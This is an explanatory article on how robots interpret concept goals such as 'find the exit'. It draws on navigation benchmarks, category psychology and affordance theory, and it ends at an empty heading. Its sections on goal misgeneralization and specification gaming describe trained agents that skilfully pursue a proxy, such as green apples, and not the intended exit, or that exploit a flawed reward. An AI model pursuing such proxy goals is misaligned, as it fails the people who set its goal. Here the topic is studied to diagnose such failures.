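# Giving robots goals as concepts, and how those concepts fail to generalize

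## What does it mean to give a robot a goal as a concept?

A robot's goal is something that somebody wants it to bring about. An engineer can state the goal as a position on a map, but most people would rather talk to a robot roughly as they talk to each other, with phrases such as "find the exit" or "bring a cup". Words like "exit" and "cup" name concepts, each covering an open-ended set of things, most of which neither the speaker nor the robot has ever seen. The robot has to work out which things in front of it belong to the set. Research on this problem draws on robotics, machine learning and the psychology of categories. Its central question is when the robot's answer will match the speaker's.

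### Ways to state a goal

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the goals of navigating robots into points, objects and areas. A point is a pair of coordinates, such as (100, 300) in metres from where the robot starts. An object goal is a category, such as "refrigerator", and an area goal is a category of place, such as "kitchen". A user can also supply a picture to request one specific car rather than any car.

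Other forms rely more on language. A route description lists steps and landmarks. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), one instruction told a robot dog to exit through the door, turn left and walk to a cardboard cutout of a person. A speaker can also state a need without naming an object. *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I need something to warm this food", from which the robot must infer that a microwave, for example, would work. Finally, a designer can use a reward signal, a number that the robot receives during training for what it does. The designer then only scores the results and doesn't describe the goal to the robot.

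A concept goal names a category, a function or a need, instead of coordinates, a picture or one particular object. Someone can tell a robot to "find the exit" without a map or a photograph, and without knowing where the exit is or whether the building has one. The same instruction also works in other buildings. The robot has to supply what the speaker left out. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent looking for a refrigerator must already know what refrigerators look like and where people tend to keep them. A robot given coordinates doesn't need this kind of knowledge, so it can't get it wrong, although it may still fail to reach its destination.

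### "Find the exit"

Suppose someone tells a robot in a second-floor meeting room of an office building to find the exit. The room's open doorway is two metres away. The robot came up from the lobby by lift and entered the office through a glass door. The nearest door to the open air is in the kitchen and leads onto a roof terrace. At the far end of the corridor, an enclosed stairway is behind a lit "Exit" sign.

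Where the robot should go depends on what the speaker means by "the exit". A person sending the robot back to its charger in the lobby means the door one came in by, which is the glass door. Someone who wants a plant carried outdoors probably means the nearest door to the outside, which leads to the terrace. A person who smells smoke means the signed emergency exit, which is the stairway. Two colleagues who would like to talk in private just want the robot out of the room, so any opening it can pass through will do. The instructions in *PoseVLN* (2026), which reports trials with another robot dog, make this last reading explicit by telling the robot to go through the open doorway and "stop once you have completely left the room".

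People's choices of exit suggest that they do not agree on a single reading either. *Investigating Exit Choice in Built Environment Evacuation combining Immersive Virtual Reality* (Lovreglio, Dillies and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in a mock furniture store in which 71% of occupants left by the door they had come in by. For their own study, the researchers told participants that they were trying out virtual meetings, then set off a fire alarm in the virtual room. The room had three exits, and the familiar one was always the farthest away, at 6 metres. Participants traded off familiarity, crowding and smoke, and no single factor dominated. This is indirect evidence about the word, because running for a door in a fire is different from calling it "the exit". Still, it makes it hard to argue that one of the four readings is obvious and the others are pedantic.

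The legal concept is narrower still. Under the US workplace rules in eCFR's *Coverage and definitions*, an exit is the protected part of an escape route, such as a fire-resistant enclosed stairway leading down from the fifth floor. The door to the street at the bottom is the "exit discharge". By this definition, a robot that walked down to the street and stopped there would have gone past the exit. eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes* requires a sign on every exit. It also requires a "Not an Exit" notice, or a label such as "closet", on doors along the way that people could mistake for an exit, which suggests that even adults sometimes misapply the word.

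### Where the robot's concept comes from

Engineers usually train a modern robot's policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action, rather than writing any of these readings into the robot. Whatever concept of an exit the robot has is implicit in that rule.

One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Another is behaviour cloning, which imitates demonstrations. A person repeatedly steers the robot to exits, and training fits the policy to the person's choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the cloned policy as a classifier, with situations as its inputs and the demonstrator's actions as its labels. Either way, the robot learns from a training distribution, which is the set of buildings, doors, objects and phrasings it met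 in training and how often it met each.

A robot usually processes the words of an instruction with a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text together and can connect "exit" with pictures of doors and signs. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs the robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems that take in images and an instruction and directly generate control commands, which excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. Developers commonly start from a VLM trained on internet data and train it further on robot data, so the resulting VLA's concept of an exit comes from those two sources rather than from the person giving the order.

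### Agreement in training, disagreement later

Suppose all the training took place in small shops with one door each. That door is the way in, the nearest way out, the door under the sign, and the only opening. A policy would earn full reward whether it headed for the sign, for the nearest opening, or back to where it came in. Neither the reward nor the demonstrator's recorded actions would distinguish these policies.

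Let $S(x)$ be the speaker's verdict on whether place $x$ is the exit, and let $L(x)$ be the verdict implicit in the learned policy. The basic problem is that training can at best ensure that $S(x) = L(x)$ for every $x$ in the training data, and gives no guarantee about any other $x$. Training on a thousand more one-door shops would not help distinguish the candidate concepts, but a single building where the sign hangs over one door and the robot came in by another would at least distinguish two of them. A proxy is a feature, like the sign, that accompanied the intended goal in training but can occur without it later.

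How likely the two concepts are to part company depends on what is new about the new case:

- A new instance is an unfamiliar example of a familiar category, such as a sliding door for a robot that has only seen hinged ones.
- A new category is one that never served as a goal in training, for instance "hatch" or "turnstile".
- A new building has an unfamiliar layout, though everything in it may be of a familiar kind.
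- A new combination puts familiar things together in an unfamiliar way: an exit sign lying on the floor of a storeroom, or the phrase "the exit behind the reception desk" for a robot that has learned about exits and about desks separately.

Researchers have not always distinguished between these. Anderson and colleagues found that some navigation studies tested agents in places they had never entered, while others first gave them the equivalent of days or weeks of training in the very scene used for the test. They asked researchers to measure and report such exposure. Even a new building can be a weak test of the concept. If its exit sign also hangs over the nearest door, the robot can succeed under any reading of "exit", and a perfect score shows only that it can find its way around. The second-floor office is a better test, even though the robot might already know glass doors, terraces,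 stairways and signs, because there these features point to different places. With VLAs, it is also harder to tell whether a category is new, since a word missing from the robot data may have appeared thousands of times in the internet data.

### Wrong goal or missing skill

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons a robot may end up in the wrong place. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, the agent may have the right goal or no discernible goal, but it lacks the skill to succeed. In a talk on the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure with an agent whose view they had corrupted by changing the contrast.

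A well-known cause of capability failure in behaviour cloning is that the demonstrations cover only the situations a skilled person gets into. A small mistake can take the robot outside those situations, where, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains, a policy with a low error on the demonstrations may still make large errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, counts this kind of mismatch, called covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. If a robot clips a door frame and cannot recover from the odd angle, that is a capability failure, not a misunderstanding of the word "exit".

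The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give turns on whether a goal explains the behaviour. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes. One hypothesis is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. Averaging over the possible reward functions, each weighted by its prior plausibility $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, gives the probability of the path:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

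The alternative hypothesis is that the path comes from a "device", a policy not optimised towards any goal, and a similar average gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths. Bayes' rule then indicates which goals best fit the behaviour. The result depends on the priors, and the method cannot identify a goal that was left out of the candidates. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities explicitly only for a small grid world, so for a real robot an observer has to rely on well-chosen trials.

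*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. It also separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the designer's specification is at fault. If the designer rewarded the robot for touching anything green, a robot that runs to green things is doing what the reward specified. If the designer rewarded it only for reaching exits and it runs to green things anyway, the specification was correct but the robot learned the wrong goal.

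*What is goal misgeneralization?*, an online explainer, gives a version of a standard example in which an agent learns to reach the exit of a maze where only the exit signs are green. When green apples are later added to the maze, the agent navigates skillfully to the apples instead. Suppose an office has a bowl of these apples in its kitchen, and a speaker wants a robot to go to the stairway marked by a green exit sign. One robot scrapes along a wall, turns on the spot and stalls in the corridor. Another crosses the office without touching a chair, passes the stairway and stops at the bowl. The second robot's behavior looks like goal misgeneralization, and an observer can check this with two more trials. If the bowl is moved and the robot stops at its new position, the robot was heading for the bowl. If the apples are removed and the robot goes to the stairway, it was able to get there all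 along. The first robot would presumably do badly in all three trials.

Anderson and colleagues recommended that a navigating agent signal when it has finished, and that evaluators judge it only at that moment, because an agent might otherwise "merely stumble upon the goal". The same signal distinguishes a robot that treats the apples as its destination from one that passes them on its way somewhere else.

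One run rarely shows whether a robot failed because it learned the wrong concept or because it carried out the right one badly. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, the robot dog sent to the cardboard cutout failed on one attempt because it turned while still inside the door opening, but succeeded on another with the same instruction, which suggests an error in execution. Success rates are even less informative. The robot dog in *PoseVLN* succeeded in 11 trials, or 61.1%, but never when the instruction was to stop at the wall opposite the doorway or to enter a specified room. Zero successes could mean either that it could not judge when it had reached the wall or that it had learned to go through doorways and paid little attention to the rest of the instruction.

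### When the speaker's concept does not settle it

Both diagnoses assume a definite intended goal, which sometimes doesn't exist. If the person in the meeting room had never thought about the terrace, there may be no fact about whether "the exit" included it. In that case, a robot waiting on the terrace has made no mistake about the speaker's concept. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this in one of their maze tests, where training left it open whether the target was a shape or a colour. They call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to go by shape.

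A speaker can also have something definite in mind and fail to say it. In *ProCompNav* (2026), the user gives the robot only a category, such as "cabinet", while thinking of one particular cabinet. The robot collects candidates and asks about features that only some of them have, until one candidate is left. Asking works well here because the user already knows the answer, whereas the person who never considered the terrace would have to decide on one when asked.

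Benchmark designers have to choose the correct answer in advance, and the choice is sometimes arbitrary. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) reports that researchers had come to interpret even the task of navigating to an object in several inconsistent ways. The failures in *OpenFrontier* (2026) include runs in which the robot reached an object that fitted the description but was not the one the benchmark had marked as correct. Such a run lowers the score just as a collision would, though the robot arguably did what it was asked to do. Qian and colleagues designed their test so that exactly one object in the scene satisfied each request, and replaced 17 selections that turned out not to be unique. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also excludes the kind of request that the office robot received.

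## How do people apply a concept to a new case?

Someone walking through an unfamiliar office can usually find the exit, the kitchen and a cup, and will mostly pick the same things a colleague would. Psychologists have studied this ability since at least the 1960s, though mainly with words like "fruit" and "furniture". Their results matter here because a robot that takes orders in words has to match the speaker's verdicts, $S(x)$. If those verdicts come in degrees, or change from one week to the next, there may be no single answer to match.

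### Concepts as definitions

The oldest account holds that a concept is a definition. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks what all pious things share and tests each answer by looking for counterexamples (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). The standard modern example is "bachelor", which philosophers traditionally analyse as an unmarried man (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Concepts*, 2005). On this view, a person applies the concept to a new case by checking every condition. Anyone who meets them all is a bachelor, and no bachelor is more of a bachelor than another.

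Defining a concept by a set of conditions is attractive partly because the same conditions serve three purposes. People learn the concept by assembling them and use it by checking them, and the word refers to whatever meets them. Smith and Medin (1981) point out that a single summary of "bird" also saves people from keeping separate descriptions of robins, chickens and a pet canary called Fluffy.

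The account lost support partly because philosophers found few definitions that survived counterexamples. In 1963 Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and despite dozens of attempts nobody has found a replacement that everyone accepts. The US workplace rules define "exit" precisely, but only because a regulator chose the word's meaning for those rules, and few people who look for an exit have read them.

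The other reason was experimental evidence that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition view is consistent with this finding but does not explain it.

### Good examples and poor ones

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch supplied much of the evidence. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 items for each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, vehicles and tools. The students rated each item from 1 (a very good example of their idea of the category) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). When Rosch split the students randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Ratings by students from the west and east coasts of the United States also correlated, at 0.92 or higher.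 In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1.

In a smaller study two years earlier, with six members from each of eight categories, Rosch had found that such ratings predict how long people take to confirm a sentence like "A (member) is a (category)". For example, people agree faster that apples are fruit than that plums are. Rosch also found that giving people the name of a colour in advance sped up their responses to good examples of it and slowed their responses to poor ones. The name seems to bring to mind something close to a good example. A speaker who says "exit" may likewise be thinking of a typical exit and not have considered the roof terrace.

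Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes an example good. They started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the things one word refers to need not have any element in common. Four items might have the elements AB, BC, CD and DE, so that each overlaps with a neighbour although nothing runs through all four. To see whether real categories are like this, Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, giving each student six words and a minute and a half per word. In this way 20 students described each of 120 items, from six categories of 20 items each. An item's family resemblance score was

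$$F(i)=\sum_{a\in A(i)} n_a$$

where $A(i)$ is the set of attributes of item $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category that have attribute $a$. If 14 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, for example, each of those 14 gets 14 points for its wheels.

Four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even these shared attributes were of little use for defining a category, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. Yet family resemblance correlated strongly with rated typicality, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a definition, even when they cannot state it, because they are thinking of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. An engineer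 who tests a robot only on the exits that first come to mind could get the same false impression.

A robot deals with particular lamps rather than the word "lamp", so another of Rosch and Mervis's experiments is closer to its situation. They showed students 90 pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Here more attributes were common to a whole category, but family resemblance still correlated with typicality, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Since correlations cannot show that shared attributes cause typicality, they also made up categories of letter strings whose overlap they could control. People learned the strings with the most overlap more easily and rated them as better examples.

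Rosch and Mervis related their score to cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature:

$$P(\text{category}\mid\text{cue})=\frac{\text{frequency of the cue in the category}}{\text{frequency of the cue in all relevant categories}}$$

Cue validity depends on the surroundings. If every lit sign in a building hangs over an exit, a lit sign has a cue validity of 1 for exits. Adding a lit sign for the toilets lowers that value.

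### Where a category ends

The agreement in Rosch's ratings weakens towards the edges of a category. In 1973 the linguist William Labov reported what people called a series of drawn vessels, some shaped like a teacup and others progressively wider. He also asked them to imagine the same vessels holding coffee, or standing on a dinner table full of mashed potato. "Cup" gave way to "bowl" gradually, with no width at which everyone switched, and imagining food made people switch earlier. In Labov's formula, a round container is a cup if its ratio of depth to width is $1\pm r$, where $r\le r_b$ and

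$$r_b=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_v.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is positive if the vessel has a certain feature, such as a handle, and zero otherwise. A handle thus makes up for some extra width. So when a robot is asked to fetch a cup, a vessel's contents can affect whether it is the right one.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their minds between sessions. A robot that correctly predicted the majority's answer about bookends would still be wrong for many speakers, and sometimes for a speaker it had been right about earlier.

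Hampton reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of people accepting an item as a member rose with its typicality, along a threshold curve. We would expect this if people accept whatever is similar enough to a prototype, a summary of the members' most common features. But there were systematic exceptions. For instance, unfamiliarity affected typicality ratings in ways that did not match the membership judgments. A robot that treated typicality as equivalent to membership could therefore reject an unusual but valid instance.

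Some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, not just indecision. Hampton and Passanisi had people rate examples and features on two occasions, and found that people agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with each other's. Two people may disagree about whether hiking is a sport because one looks for physical effort and the other for rules. Or both may look for effort but require different amounts of it. Asking "what do you need it for?" might help a robot learn which features matter to the speaker, but wouldn't tell it how much of each the speaker requires.

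People also don't nest their categories as neatly as a definition would require. They tend to agree that chairs are furniture and that a car seat is a kind of chair, but not that a car seat is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, found that people accept general statements such as "chairs are furniture" while knowing of counterexamples. A robot that reasoned step by step from "car seat" to "chair" to "furniture" would count a car seat as furniture when the speaker would not.

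### An average or a collection of cases

None of this shows what people store when they learn a category. Rosch warned in a later chapter that the principles she proposed there were not a model of how adults categorize things. To study what people store, psychologists turned to artificial materials because they could control people's previous exposure to them.

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele published a study of how people classify patterns of dots. In studies of this kind, experimenters usually place nine dots at random to make a prototype, then move each dot a little to make distorted versions. Participants practise sorting the distortions of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes themselves. Posner and Keele found that, after practice, people classified the unseen prototypes more easily than other new patterns from the same categories. Those who had practised on more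 varied patterns were also better at classifying heavily distorted new patterns.

One possible explanation is that people average the cases they have seen and compare new cases with the average. Posner and Keele left open whether people form the average while learning or only work something out when they see the new pattern. In exemplar models, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 and Robert Nosofsky extended in 1986, people store individual cases and compare a new case with all of them, without forming an average. In these models, a prototype is easy to classify because it is in the middle of the stored cases, fairly close to many of them.

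In a common form of the model, the similarity between a new case $x$ and a stored case $y$ falls exponentially with their distance:

$$s(x,y)=e^{-d(x,y)},\qquad d(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-y_k|$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of feature $k$, and the weight $w_k$ expresses how much attention the person pays to that feature. Because the distance is a sum inside an exponential, every mismatch multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1, so a case that matches on most features but badly fails on a heavily weighted one ends up with little similarity. The probability that the person puts $x$ in category $A$ rather than $B$ is the share of the total similarity that comes from the members of $A$:

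$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}s(x,a)}{\sum_{a\in A}s(x,a)+\sum_{b\in B}s(x,b)}$$

A prototype model can use the same expressions, with a single average case in place of each sum.

Medin and Schaffer designed an experiment for which the two models make different predictions. Participants learned to sort nine items into five As and four Bs. Each item had four features, and each feature had two possible values, written here as 1 or 0. The prototype of the As, made up of their most common features, was 1111. One A, 1110, shared three features with the prototype, and another, 1010, shared only two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier to learn. However, 1110 was one feature away from two Bs and only one other A, whereas 1010 was one feature away from two As and no Bs. An exemplar model therefore predicts that 1010 is easier, and participants did make fewer mistakes on it. At least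 30 studies have used the same arrangement of features, with materials ranging from yearbook photographs to drawings of rocket ships.

Experiments with dot patterns favour the view that people compare new cases with a prototype. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* examines how quickly performance drops as patterns get further from the prototype. If people compare new patterns with the practised ones surrounding the prototype, the drop should be gentle, because the prototype itself is some way from all of them. If they compare new patterns with the prototype, the drop should be steep, which is what the study found. Perhaps people remember items individually when there are only nine, and summarize when there is more to learn. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers gradually came to accept that people use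 prototypes, exemplars and theoretical knowledge.

### Which features count

For a robot that has to find exits, the weights may matter more than the choice between these models. Suppose that every exit someone knows has a lit sign, a push bar and a way outside. They now come across two new doors. A plain garden door has the way outside but no sign or bar. Another door has the sign and the bar but leads to a sealed stairwell. Writing 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent gives the following similarities to the known exits:

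| Door | Sign | Bar | Way outside | Similarity with weights 1, 1, 1 | Similarity with weights 0.1, 0.1, 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Garden door | 0 | 0 | 1 | $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$ | $e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$ |
| Sealed door | 1 | 1 | 0 | $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ | $e^{-2.8}\approx 0.06$ |

With equal weights, the sealed door is the better exit. The garden door is better whenever $w_{\text{sign}}+w_{\text{bar}}<w_{\text{outside}}$, and much better when nearly all the weight is on the way outside.

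A person cannot tell from the known exits which weights are right, because the exits are identical in all three features and the distance between any two of them is zero whatever the weights. It also makes no difference here whether the person has stored a prototype or a hundred separate exits, since the prototype and every exit have the features 1, 1, 1.

Examples of what is not an exit will not necessarily help either. Suppose the person also sees a cupboard door with none of the three features, and compares each new door with this cupboard and one known exit. Both sets of weights add up to 3, so the similarity between the cupboard and the exit is $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$ in either case, and both sets classify these two training examples equally well. But the garden door has a 27% chance of counting as an exit under the equal weights and a 93% chance under the others, while for the sealed door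 the chances are 73% and 7%. As with the one-door shops, more examples of the same kind would not settle which weights to use.

Nosofsky's work suggests that people shift their attention towards features that separate the categories they are learning. That helps only if some examples have one feature without the others. People can also rely on knowing why the features go together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of flu, where we know that the virus causes the runny nose. Children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. Someone who knows that people put up exit signs to direct others to a way out has a reason to choose the second set of weights even if they have never seen a garden door, at least if the goal is to get outside.

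This has led some psychologists to compare concepts to small scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this comparison. If a concept gets its content from the whole theory around it, and no two people hold quite the same theory, it is hard to explain how they can share a concept. A speaker and a robot would be an extreme case, although they may only need to agree about the doors in the building.

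### Concepts in combination

Instructions seldom consist of one noun. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected in 1981 that prototypes do not combine in the way that phrases require. In the version of prototype theory they criticized, an item belongs to a category to some degree $c$ between 0 and 1, and its degree of membership in a combination is the lower of the two:

$$c_{A\wedge B}(x)=\min\big(c_A(x),c_B(x)\big)$$

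Suppose a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. By this rule, it can score at most 0.3 as a pet fish, but most people would call it an excellent example of one. The Stanford entry adds that people think of pet fish as brightly coloured, which is not typical of pets or of fish, and that a phrase like "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" has no prototype.

James Hampton replied that people understand such phrases by merging the features of both concepts into a new prototype, rather than by intersecting two sets. They keep the important features and drop those that clash. A guppy can then match the new prototype better than it matches either original. The best evidence for this is a logical error in Hampton's 1988 experiments, where people who denied that chess was a sport could still accept it as "a sport which is a game". Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive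 Categories Overextended?*, confirmed the tendency in four experiments, and it persisted when participants judged only membership, not typicality.

The reply explains the guppy better than the chairs, because merging features can't reveal whether a chair was bought on a Wednesday. People seem able both to blend concepts and to check a phrase's conditions one by one when the phrase calls for it. They also rely on what they already know about the combination. A fire door, for example, is built to hold back a fire and need not lead out of the building. A robot might not guess this from "fire" and "door" alone.

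Osherson and Smith proposed that a concept has two parts: a prototype, used for quick recognition, and a "core", which contains the conditions that decide careful judgments and allow concepts to combine. It is hard to say what the core contains. If it is a definition, we still have the old problem of finding definitions.

### What makes a boat a boat

Function was the most popular candidate for the core of artefact concepts. Chairs can vary more in appearance than in use, and in an earlier experiment by Lance Rips, people tended to call an umbrella-shaped object a lampshade when they learned it had been made as one. In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989), Malt and Johnson tested whether an object needs the usual function to belong to a category, and whether having that function is enough. They published a fuller study in 1992.

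They first tested whether having the right function is enough for an object to belong to a category. For each of 12 categories, they described one object with ordinary physical features and one with unusual features that could still do the same job. The unusual sweater was made of rubber, had buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, and gave extra warmth when worn over a shirt. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to the category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"). The ordinary objects averaged 6.58 and the unusual ones 4.35. Five of the 12 unusual objects scored below the midpoint of 4, although each had the standard function.

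In a second experiment, 56 people read about objects that looked normal but had some other purpose, and rated whether each still belonged to its usual category. One possible boat was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but it collected marine samples under sterile conditions and could never carry people. Across the 12 categories, objects that could not serve the usual function averaged 4.14, just above the midpoint, and seven of them were individually above it. Those with a function related to the usual one averaged 5.17. Function clearly influenced the ratings, but it was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for belonging to a category.

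Someone who thinks people classify objects by function could object that Malt and Johnson described the functions too narrowly, and that boats exist to carry anything over water. Malt and Johnson answer that this broader function also fits rafts and life preservers, so people could not use it to tell which things are boats.

In 1996 the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed instead that something is a boat if its maker successfully intended it to be one, and that both form and use are evidence of that intention. This accounts for the sampling vessel, since nobody would build something with a sail, an anchor and a hull without meaning to build a boat. It also explains why a broken chair is still a chair. The account is less help to someone who has to decide from appearances, because intentions are not visible. A robot would have to rely on form and use. Exit signs are unusual because they show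 what the people who ran the building intended.

These accounts can lead to different answers about the sealed stairwell, which looks like an exit and was intended as one by the architect, but doesn't let anyone leave. A person could reasonably say "yes, that's an exit, but it's blocked" and still be annoyed with a robot that led them there. Malt and Johnson's participants were deciding what to call a thing, whereas someone who asks for an exit usually wants to get out, so a robot could name everything in the building correctly and still take them to the wrong place.

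### Categories made for a purpose

*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories made for a purpose, such as "ways for me to get out of here." Another example is things to take from one's home during a fire, which includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have few features in common, and each resembles many things outside the category more than it resembles the other members. Common categories such as "bird" follow clusters of features that tend to occur together, such as having feathers, flying and building nests, whereas a category made for a purpose groups things from different clusters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the members of a similar list would not look like a category at all outside the context of a fire.

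Barsalou tested whether some members of such categories are better examples than others. Participants read a short scene and the name of a category, such as "things that could fall on your head" or "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". They then sorted six items into members and non-members, and ranked all six by how good an example each was. The categories had typicality gradients as strong as those of fruit or furniture, but the links in memory between each category and its members were much weaker. Barsalou cautions that a handful of categories cannot represent all of them, but the results do show that people can grade examples of a category they have just invented.

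People can apply a concept to a new case partly because context brings out features that otherwise stay in the background. In Barsalou's example, the word "basketball" may always make people think of roundness, but it makes them think of floating only when the context involves water. Even a complete list of an object's usual features might therefore omit the one that matters for an unusual task.

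In a 1985 paper, Barsalou compared what makes an example good in the two kinds of category. Closeness to the average member mattered most in common categories. It made no detectable difference in categories that serve a goal, where the best examples were those nearest an ideal. The ideal food for a diet has no calories, even though nearly all the foods dieters eat have some. This limits what a robot can learn by collecting examples and averaging them. The average of all the ways people have left buildings is probably an ordinary door at the end of a corridor, but for someone trapped on the ground floor by smoke, the best exit may be a window, if they can climb through it.

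## What does it mean to define a goal by what it allows one to do?

A person who asks for a way out, or for something to sit on, is asking for anything that permits a certain action. Defining the goal by that action avoids some of the trouble with definitions and typical examples, because nobody has to decide whether a ground-floor window is really an exit. But whether something meets the goal then depends on the user's body as well as the place, since the window is a way out only for someone who can climb through it.

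### A relation between a place and a body

The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface that is level, flat, extended and rigid affords support. A physicist could measure all four properties, but how extended and rigid the surface must be depends on the animal, so a pond supports a water bug and not a person. If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, whether it is a ledge or a couch, though an adult's seat may be too high for a child. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but needs a handle to grasp a ten-inch one.

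Affordances do not change with what someone wants. Kurt Koffka had thought that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that it always affords posting letters for anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system, and that a person's needs only influence whether they notice. In the office, whether a certain body can take the stairway down to the street depends on the stairway and the body, so measuring the stairs cannot reveal whether the speaker wants the stairway.

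Gibson also held that people can perceive an affordance without first classifying the object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and someone who sees what they can do with it can call it whatever they like. If that is right, a robot with no concept of a door could find a way out of a room by looking for gaps it fits through, though it would still have to know that "find the exit" is a request to get out.

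### Stairs and doorways

Warren, in *Perceiving affordances* (1984), tested the idea on stairs, in three experiments that varied the height of the steps relative to people's legs. A biomechanical model predicted the highest step that a person could climb without using their hands. Suppose the climber stands on one straight leg, so that the hip is at leg length $L$ above the ground, and puts the other foot on a step of height $R$ with the knee fully bent. The lower leg, of length $L_2$, goes up from the step to the knee, and the thigh, of length $L_1$, comes back down to the hip. The two routes to the hip must give the same height, so $R+L_2-L_1=L$, and the highest possible step is

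$$R_{\max}=L+L_1-L_2.$$

People's judgments by eye matched the model. OUHSC's *Climbability*, a teaching page, puts the highest climbable step at 88% of leg length, measured as standing height minus sitting height. The limit is about 75 cm for someone who is 180 cm tall standing and 95 cm sitting, and about 64 cm for someone who measures 155 cm and 82 cm, so only the first person could climb a 70 cm step.

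Warren also found that people preferred the step height that took the least energy to climb, about a quarter of leg length. *To afford or not to afford* (Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, 2007), a paper on using the theory to control robots, reviews this distinction between critical points, where an action stops being possible, and optimal points, where it is easiest. Someone who asks a robot for stairs they can manage probably wants comfortable ones, but a robot given only the critical point could choose steps more than three times as high.

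In 1987 Warren and Whang did the same for doorways. Both small and large people turned their shoulders when an opening was less than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, which is 52 cm for 40 cm shoulders and 65 cm for 50 cm shoulders. When people stood still and only judged whether they could walk straight through, the boundary was lower, at about 1.16 times their shoulder width.

A person judging this by eye needs the width of the opening in units of their own body. Eye height can serve as the unit, because the horizon crosses the walls at the height of the viewer's eyes. Warren and Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor that viewers saw, which made narrower openings look passable. If a viewer's eyes are 160 cm above the real floor and the visible floor is 20 cm higher, a 60 cm opening looks as wide as one of $60\times 160/140\approx 69$ cm. A robot could make the same mistake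 if someone moved its camera and forgot to update its settings.

The exact ratios are less reliable than they look because researchers have defined critical points in very different ways, for instance as the smallest doorway that allows passage or the highest barrier that makes people duck (Franchak and Adolph, 2014). Franchak and Adolph prefer to treat an affordance as a probability of success, which rises gradually as a doorway gets wider. The acceptable probability then depends on how bad failure would be. A 50% chance may be good enough when the worst outcome is a bumped elbow, but not on a steep staircase.

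### An exit for whom?

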